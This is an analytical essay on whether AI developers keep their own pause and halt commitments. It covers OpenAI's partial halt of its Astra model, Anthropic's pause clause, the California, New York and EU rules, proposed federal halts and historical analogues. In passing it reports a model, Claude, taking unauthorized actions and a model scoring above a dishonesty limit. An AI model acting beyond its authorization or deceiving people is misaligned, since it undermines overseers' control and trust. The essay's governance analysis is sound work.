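The AI Security Institute, a British government body, later provided stronger evidence about Astra's abilities. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, where the designers had not planted any way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through in every run they completed, whereas Sol never did. The institute wrote that the results "highlight a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026".

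In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9's main caveats are that the simulation had no security team trying to stop the intruder and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

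Even with those caveats, the test makes the September rating look sound, since both models got into a well-defended network without human help. It doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to resume work and release the model, because the institute switched off the cyber safeguards before testing. Most public evidence about the strength of those safeguards still comes from tests that OpenAI ran or arranged.

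### Did the framework require a full halt?

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was still in force that summer. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called it "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The framework's rule for Critical cyber capabilities requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra, and none of its three posts on the case mentioned this rule.

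Whether that was a breach depends partly on when the duty began. If it began only when OpenAI formally rated the model Critical, on 1 September, OpenAI never had to halt, because by then it considered its safeguards sufficient. The framework also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but for these it promised additional safeguards during development and did not explicitly mention a halt. That is close to what it did in August. OpenAI compared the case to June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards in advance as its models approached the High level in biology.

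A company could abuse this reading by delaying the formal rating until its safeguards were ready. There's no sign that OpenAI did so. It announced its doubts a day after forming them, then spent 25 days gathering evidence and tightening security. Still, if strong suspicion isn't enough to trigger the halt, the rule doesn't apply during the weeks when the company knows least about what it has built.

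The other difficulty is whether a company can halt development piece by piece. Most readers would take "halt further development" to mean all work on the model. OpenAI instead sorted the work and stopped whatever failed its new requirements. In OpenAI's defence, a halt is meant to prevent development without adequate protection, and the company says the workloads that continued had that protection. Axios and Constantin both presented the August measures as following the framework. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution".

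The rule was partly a placeholder. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI then had almost 16 months to write the missing standard, but when it needed one, it was still introducing stricter controls. In the three posts, it didn't identify any document as its Critical standard.

The hold on the largest reinforcement learning run comes closest to what the rule describes. OpenAI paused such runs while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment, and restarted the largest only after the new requirements were in place. The July incident may have been as much a reason for this halt as the threshold was.

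OpenAI's partial pause probably complied with the wording of its framework, largely because that wording is so loose, but it was less than an ordinary reader of "halt further development" would have expected.

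## Can anyone make a developer keep its promise to stop?

California can sue a large AI developer for breaking a stop clause in the framework the developer publishes under state law. But the law doesn't require the developer to include such a clause, and the developer can remove it at any time. The European Union comes closer to imposing a general duty not to proceed. The US government has already forced one halt without relying on any company's promise.

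### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and "comply with" it, which makes the company's own promises in the framework legally binding.

The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors, but halting is not one of them. The closest is how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. None covers the decision to continue training, so a framework without a stop clause can satisfy the law.

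California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a developer that fails to follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the section doesn't provide for an order to stop. A million dollars is about a thousandth of one percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. The section also doesn't specify whether each day of a continuing breach counts as a new violation. The nuclear regulator's maximum fines did accumulate daily and would have passed $1 million on the ninth day.

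### Breaking the clause, or changing it first

Suppose two developers have the same clause requiring them to halt training if a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability before the safeguards are ready. On 1 March, each finds that its model has reached that level, and the safeguards are still two months away.

A developer that keeps training after promising to stop, without amending its framework, breaks the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If it also tells the public that it is following its framework, it commits a second violation, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. To enforce the law, the attorney general has to learn of the violation. The developer must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but these might not cover a model still in training. An employee is more likely to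 reveal the violation, and according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the law protects certain staff who report violations to the attorney general or to federal authorities.

The other developer changes "will halt" to "may halt" on 1 March and keeps training. It has until 31 March to publish the new version with a justification. The law sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject it. The section does not settle whether the old clause stays in force until the developer publishes the new one, so a prosecutor could argue that it does. The developer could avoid that argument by publishing on the same day it makes the change. It would then apparently have complied with the law, although it had trained the same model with the same missing safeguards.

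Anthropic wrote that the law ensures developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", which is accurate, but developers can still abandon them openly. Publicity may deter a company from changing a clause just as it takes effect, because the company would have to explain itself while holding a model it had recently called too dangerous to keep training. It would also have to summarise its risk assessments when it released that model. But publicity did not stop Anthropic from giving up its own promise to pause, a decision it explained publicly and at length.

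The law also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a company can be penalized for carrying on if it promised to halt, but not if it only said it may halt. Since the clause is optional, a cautious lawyer would probably advise keeping it vague or putting it somewhere else.

### Two companies, two documents each

Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, but its promises to delay are in its scaling policy, which it describes as voluntary. In the policy, Anthropic explains that it wants to keep the text focused on the most central measures and will deal with differing regulatory requirements "through separate documents". This is a sensible way to organise the documents, but it probably leaves the promises to delay outside the duty that California can enforce.

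Anthropic's account of the compliance framework describes tiers for evaluating capabilities, safeguards, protection of model weights and responses to safety incidents. Neither that account nor the summary in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) mentions a commitment to halt. If the full framework has no such commitment, Anthropic could break its promises to delay without breaching the document it wrote for the state. The attorney general might argue that a company cannot escape the duty by choosing which document to call its framework, but that argument is untested.

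The ban on misleading statements is broader because it covers what a developer says anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have paused could therefore face a penalty whichever document contained the promise. It is much harder to accuse a company of lying if it sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind.

OpenAI has likewise kept its explicit duty to halt development out of the framework it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. California's attorney general therefore probably never had the power to settle the dispute over whether OpenAI's partial pause on Astra was enough.

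### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers, reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. New York would probably treat the developer that ignored its trigger and the one that rewrote it much as California would.

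Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required a yearly audit, from 2030, of whether each developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, but CalMatters' summary of the final law mentions no such requirement. An auditor could catch a developer that ignored its pause clause, but would be unlikely to fault one that changed the clause first.

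The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that have accepted the code's safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must deal with them before proceeding, if necessary by withholding or withdrawing the model.

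Each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether a model meets them. But it cannot remove the duty by editing its framework, because the duty is in the code. The developer that changed "will" to "may" would gain nothing unless it also loosened its criteria, and it would have to justify that change. A company could abandon the code, but it would then have to show that it complied with the Act in some other way.

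The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3 percent is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. Neither the Commission nor California's attorney general appears to have penalised a developer yet for continuing when its own framework required it to stop.

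### Pressure from inside and from reviewers

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate (ARI, 2026). They complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into whether AI companies were following "even their own commitments", and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

Anthropic has since voluntarily let in some outsiders. Amodei writes that the company committed to hosting evaluators with access like an employee's and has begun working with them. METR's review in November showed the value of such access by revealing how close Anthropic had come to its own threshold for automated research, but METR could only publish its disagreement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December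 to hire external safety auditors.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have more formal power than any reviewer, because either can refuse to approve a risk report that relies on what rivals are doing. But the board can rewrite the policy without the trust's approval. These internal rules therefore have the same weakness as SB 53, which is that a developer can change a promise more easily than it can depart from one.

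Securities law may have encouraged Anthropic to be candid with investors in November, but it does not require a company to keep a safety promise if the company has accurately described the promise and its right to change it.

Lawsuits over actual harm might do more to enforce a promise to stop. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. If a company had ignored its own stop clause, that would count against it in such a case. But victims could sue only after suffering the harm that a pause trigger is supposed to prevent.

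### The halt that Washington imposed in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence for distributing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to the public, and the public lost access to both models. In a letter, lawmakers called this a significant new use of export-control authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national-security concerns (Miller, 2026).

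The halt lasted 18 days and did not result from a stop clause. It applied to distribution, so it did not by itself prevent Anthropic from training more models. Ten days before the halt began, President Trump signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models.

On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the government's supposedly voluntary review has become compulsory in practice. The progressive think tank often criticises the administration, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It objects more strongly to the administration's refusal to publish its framework for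 reviewing models. Five Democratic senators also asked for the standards behind what the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026) called "unpredictable oversight".

A company cannot prepare for a trigger it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials have applied it fairly. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because it was already in court fighting the Defense Department's attempt to label it a supply-chain risk.

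### Federal proposals for imposed halts

Several proposals before Congress would put such powers into law. None had passed by early December.

| Proposal | Who could impose the halt | What would stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release of an advanced model without approval | Sen. Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Release of a dangerous model; emergency halts | Discussion draft in the House, with one Republican backer |
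| FRONTIER Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Dangerous models | Revised House bill |
| "Kill switch" bill | Department of Homeland Security | A model, in certain emergencies | Bipartisan House bill, reported in July |
| Waiting period | Not settled | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors, for 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal |

The MONITOR Act would reverse the usual burden by barring a company from releasing an advanced model until it had approval, so delay or doubt would keep the model off the market. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise the administration's present approach. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the narrower emergency power.

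The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into development. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models both before internal use and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also require a company to "specify" and "adhere to bounds" on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. Under that wording, a company might draft its own limit and the government would enforce it, much as a reactor owner proposes the terms of its licence.

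*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes her as wanting a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise". The law would include an emergency power, which Jacobs described as being for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This power would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The danger test may be difficult to meet in time. Nuclear regulators waited at Davis-Besse even though they needed only to lack reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

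Anthropic has reportedly favoured a similarly high threshold for government action. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported in October that the company had given lawmakers a draft that would let the government act against models only over imminent, catastrophic risks. In his November essay, Amodei also wants limits on how companies use models that have not yet endangered anyone.

His proposed waiting period would begin when a company finished training a new frontier model. This gives it an advantage over most pause triggers, because nobody would have to decide whether the model was dangerous. The law would still have to define a new frontier model, and inspectors would need to see what the company did with it internally. Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference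 between the proposal and Anthropic's version as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies.

Even the longer wait might delay superintelligence only briefly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day rule would postpone it by about four months and a 14-day rule by 37 days, because companies would continue research with their previous model, which would be only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so it does not independently support Lifland's similar figures.

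Amodei calls his plan an early outline of possible legislation. The bills face a more immediate obstacle, because any that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The leading bills would at least leave stronger state laws in place. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had been working in September on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws.

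## How often have halts bound their authors, and what explains the difference?

In five of the earlier cases, people declared a halt without a trigger written in advance. Two of those halts clearly stopped the people who declared them, and another stopped only some of the people who declared it. Triggers written in advance have a worse record, except in nuclear power, where a regulator can enforce them.

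The table shows the answers to the seven questions for nine cases. "Yes" in the last column means that stopping kept the authors from doing work they would otherwise have done. "Partly" means this was true of only some authors or some of the work.

| Halt | Who wrote it, and who had to stop | Condition set beforehand, and who judged it | What it left out | Who paid | Who could lift it | Author bound? |
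|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter, 1974 | Eleven biologists; the whole field | None | Most animal DNA | Scientists with plans for the deferred experiments | Scientists, at Asilomar | Partly |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 39 researchers; themselves | None | Other H5N1 work | The signatories | The signatories | Yes |
| Funding pause, 2014 | US government; outside laboratories | None; officials decided which projects it covered | Exempted and privately funded work | Researchers | US government | No |
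| Reactor licence terms | Owner, with NRC approval; the owner | Yes; owner's staff, with NRC audits | Brief exceptions from the NRC | Owner | Owner, after repairs | Yes, by law |
| NRC orders | NRC; reactor owners | Only a general legal test; NRC | Plants the NRC chose to leave running | Owners | NRC | No |
| Davis-Besse, 2001–02 | Owner's licence terms and an NRC draft order; the owner | Yes; NRC staff | Operation until 16 February | Owner | NRC | No |
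| Anthropic's pause clause, 2023–26 | Anthropic; itself | Yes; Anthropic | Cases covered by the footnote on rivals | Nobody | Anthropic | No halt |
| OpenAI's Astra halt, 2026 | OpenAI; itself | Yes; OpenAI | Work that met the new security rules | OpenAI | OpenAI | Partly |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Anthropic; itself | None | Smaller-scale research | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |

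Some of these verdicts are debatable. Baltimore is the only signatory of the Berg letter with a documented loss from the letter itself, since Berg had already given up his own experiment in 1971. Anthropic's delay counts as a "yes" only if the company would have started training in November, as Amodei says. The reactor terms are a class of rules, and they count as self-binding only because owners propose them.

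### Counting the halts

The five halts declared on the spot were the Berg letter, the bird-flu moratorium, the funding pause, the NRC's orders and Anthropic's delay. Two of them, the bird-flu moratorium and Anthropic's delay, bound their authors. The Berg letter is a third if partial halts count. The funding pause and the NRC's orders instead stopped other people's work.

Four cases had a condition written in advance, and it was met in three. Reactor owners generally obey their conditions. At Davis-Besse, nozzles were leaking in breach of the licence, but the NRC let the reactor run, in effect waiving the condition. OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level, and OpenAI obeyed a narrow reading of its rule. So one of the three conditions was fully obeyed, or two if OpenAI's partial halt counts.

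Anthropic's clause is harder to classify because the company never declared that it had to pause. It narrowed its security standard just before applying it, and later withdrew its promise to pause. Including the clause would lower the figures to one in four and two in four.

Whether partial halts count matters most for the AI companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has obeyed a written condition to stop, unless partial halts are included, in which case OpenAI has done so once.

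### Why these counts give no general rate

The five on-the-spot halts are not a random sample. They are famous cases, partly because something unusual happened. Biologists who quietly drop an experiment and companies that quietly ignore a warning leave no record. Even in a random sample, two out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 5 and 85 percent.

The rows also differ too much in size to count equally, since one covers decades of operation at many reactors and another covers a single summer at one company.

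Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes another halt, announced around the start of September. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. This was a partial halt declared on the spot, so including it would raise the looser count from three in five to four in six.

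That pause and OpenAI's were not independent, which also makes it harder to calculate a rate. Fortune (2026) reports that both followed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and a series of incidents with AI models. In the letter, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry thought the letter had directly caused the pauses. A commentator who posts as Roon welcomed the pauses but said that next time they should be done proactively.

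### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Comparing many companies that made voluntary promises with many that didn't gives a better estimate of how much such promises achieve, and the chemical industry allows this comparison. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's main US trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

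King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996 by 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and type.

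The companies that joined polluted more than similar companies and did not improve faster after joining. Members improved more slowly than non-members in two of the statistical models, but the gap was not statistically significant in two others that controlled for lasting differences between individual companies or plants. The study is good evidence that membership didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm. King and Lenox also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully.

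Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half during the study. Lenox later credited the improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). The industry responded to the study by saying it had since replaced the codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

Responsible Care is better evidence about general promises than about pause triggers, because its codes prescribed good practice without setting a level of pollution at which a plant had to stop. Defenders of scaling policies can fairly say that a trigger fixes this weakness, but King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties, and most scaling policies have none either. They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which twice disclosed its assessments to the NRC. In one of those cases the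 NRC ordered a shutdown, presumably at Peach Bottom, since GAO counted no other enforcement shutdown. King later concluded, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

Sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. None required a company to stop anything. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one.

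The average score was 53 percent, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Eleven scored zero on protecting their model weights, and the average for that promise was 17 percent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible with 11 zeros and no full marks.)

These scores depend as much on what companies disclose as on what they do. A company may protect its model weights well and have good reason not to explain how, so some scores are probably too low. Others are too high, because companies that made no audio or visual models received full marks for the promise to label AI-generated audio and visual content.

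The easiest Seoul commitment to check is the promise to publish a safety framework. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported in February that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept their promise.

The companies that published frameworks left themselves a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Most companies used phrases such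 as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Harsh scores were to be expected, because one of the researchers was Siméon Campos, the early critic of scaling policies, and the criteria follow a proposal he co-wrote. The scores also cover only what companies wrote, and what they do may be better or worse.

Commitments have weakened further since then. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found in July that the largest companies had weakened key promises. The institute gave none of them a grade above C+.

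xAI is the clearest example of a company disregarding its own written condition. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI adopted a dishonesty limit of 50 percent on the MASK benchmark in August 2025. A week later, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

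Gallagher also describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated High for cybersecurity. That rating appeared to require safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. These examples show that companies have reinterpreted conditions when a model was ready for release, but not how often, because Gallagher works for The Midas Project, which looks for broken promises.

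### Tying oneself to the mast

People normally prefer more options to fewer, as the political theorist Jon Elster points out in *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). But someone who expects to be tempted later may do better by removing the tempting option now. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. The economist Thomas Schelling opened *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) with the same story. Semafor reports that an Anthropic board member used the image in 2026, explaining that the company's new policy would allow more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

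Ulysses stayed tied to the mast because he could not undo the ropes and his crew had orders to ignore him. A company that writes a voluntary pause trigger has no one in the crew's position, because its staff answer to the same managers and board who will want to be released from the pause.

*Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (Schelling, 1984) lists ways people can make it harder to go back on a decision. They can hand authority to someone else, as a drinker hands over the car keys, submit to surveillance, or arrange a delay in the hope that the temptation passes. For rules that people must enforce on themselves, Schelling recommended bright lines, advance notice of any lapse, and no exceptions. He also preferred qualitative limits to quantitative ones where possible.

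Reactor owners have given up the power to excuse themselves from a licence term, which only the NRC can do. Anthropic has accepted some surveillance by letting METR see unredacted documents, but its pause clause did badly on the rest of Schelling's list. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, made the requirement only implicit ("implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training"), and a footnote allowed exceptions. The threshold for automated research is weak in the way quantitative limits are, since Anthropic could come very close to it and still report being below it. A fixed wait after every new model is a clearer limit.

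Elster once treated constitutions as a society's way of binding itself, but according to doc.surf's summary of his book, he later argued that framers often want to bind other people, such as future majorities. The 2014 funding pause and the NRC's orders fit his later view better than his earlier one.

### When is it worth keeping a halt?

A simple inequality can make the problem more precise. Suppose an author cares only about costs. A halt then holds if

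*weekly cost × number of weeks < cost of open breach*

and also

*weekly cost × number of weeks < cost of amending the rule.*

The net weekly loss from a halt is what the author loses by stopping, minus anything it gains, such as better safety or a better reputation. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so a halt could offset some of the company's losses by helping it recruit. The consequences of open breach include fines, lawsuits and lost trust. The burdens of amending include public embarrassment and obtaining any required approval.

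In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a company loses $100 million for each week it stops. Openly breaching its rule would cost $2 billion, and amending the rule would cost $1 billion. A six-week halt costs $600 million, less than either alternative, so the company stops. A 26-week halt costs $2.6 billion, so the company amends the rule, which is now the cheapest option.

For any halt between 10 and 20 weeks, whether the company stops depends entirely on how easily it can change the rule. A 15-week halt costs $1.5 billion. At that cost, the company would rather amend the rule than stop, but it would rather stop than openly break the rule. If it needed a regulator's consent to amend the rule and could not get it, it would stop.

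Rivals shorten the pause a company will tolerate if each week costs more than the last. Suppose the loss starts at $100 million a week and rises by $20 million each week as competitors pull ahead and customers leave. Six weeks then cost $900 million and seven cost $1.12 billion, so the company would amend its policy rather than stop for seven weeks. If the weekly cost stayed at $100 million, it would tolerate a pause of almost ten weeks.

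Whether a halt has a fixed end date also affects whether its author keeps to it. With a fixed date, the remaining wait gets shorter every week, so an author who accepts the halt on the first day has less and less reason to abandon it. If work can resume only when some difficult problem has been solved, the expected wait may not get shorter, and it may grow if the problem turns out to be harder than the author thought.

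In practice, the consequences of breaching a policy and of amending it are partly linked. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments by rewriting them. If enough people think so, amending a policy hurts the company almost as much as openly breaching it. But Anthropic completed its record share sale nine months after the rewrite, so the damage was bearable, at least with investors. Revision also appears to have become routine, since the company's changelog lists nine versions of the policy published between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

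### Which explanation fits the cases?

The gap between the two counts partly reflects how halts begin. Anyone who declares a halt on the spot is willing to stop that day, but someone who wrote a trigger three years ago may no longer be willing when its conditions are met, which is the situation triggers are meant for. Voluntary halts declared on the spot should therefore look better in any such comparison, even if written triggers do some good.

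Most cases in the table fit the explanation that halts bind their own authors when they are expected to be short. Anthropic's delay was set at six weeks, and the signatories of the Berg letter expected to reconsider after about seven months. OpenAI said at the start that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The halts that lasted for years, such as the funding pause and the order keeping Three Mile Island 1 shut, bound people other than their authors. The bird-flu moratorium is the main exception, since its authors planned to stop for 60 days and stopped for a year. Nobody in the table promised at the outset to stop their own work for several years, so these cases don't directly test whether such a promise would hold.

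The bird-flu researchers may have been patient because their main competitors had stopped too, as had Berg's. Anthropic and OpenAI stopped work while rivals continued, so competition does not rule out a halt, but it probably limits how long one can last. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and the gaps between the US companies are smaller still. If a company led by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead.

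The amount of money at stake explains less than one might expect. Anthropic and OpenAI had far more to lose than the biologists of 1974, yet both stopped some of their work, and reactor owners shut down despite the expense. It is more useful to compare what an organization loses by halting with what it loses by escaping the halt. A rich company can afford to stop for six weeks. But as Gallagher notes, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard scaling policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause clause is consistent with that prediction, although the company gave other reasons as well.

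The short halts did not need outside enforcement. No law required the bird-flu researchers or Anthropic to stop, but in both cases a government was considering stricter limits, and the researchers admitted that they hoped to avoid an imposed halt. The threat may have had some of the effect of a penalty, as King's later research would suggest. Enforcement seems to matter more for conditions written in advance. Reactor licence terms are the only such conditions in the table that authors generally obey in full.

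Who judges the trigger also matters, but an independent judge does not guarantee a halt. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, objects that AI developers define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, said that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's staff had no revenue at stake and still let the reactor run. A clear measurement does not guarantee a halt either. Nobody disputed the score of xAI's coding model, but the company decided that the limit did not apply to that model.

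Control over exceptions best fits the cases with written conditions. A reactor owner can't exempt itself from its licence, but OpenAI could decide that halting some of the work on Astra was enough, xAI could exempt a coding model, and Anthropic could delete its promise. In terms of the inequality, an outside body can make it very hard for a company to amend its own rule or excuse itself from it. This explanation is fitted to a handful of known cases, so it needs testing on others. It also doesn't account for Davis-Besse, where the owner needed the regulator's permission to keep running and got it.
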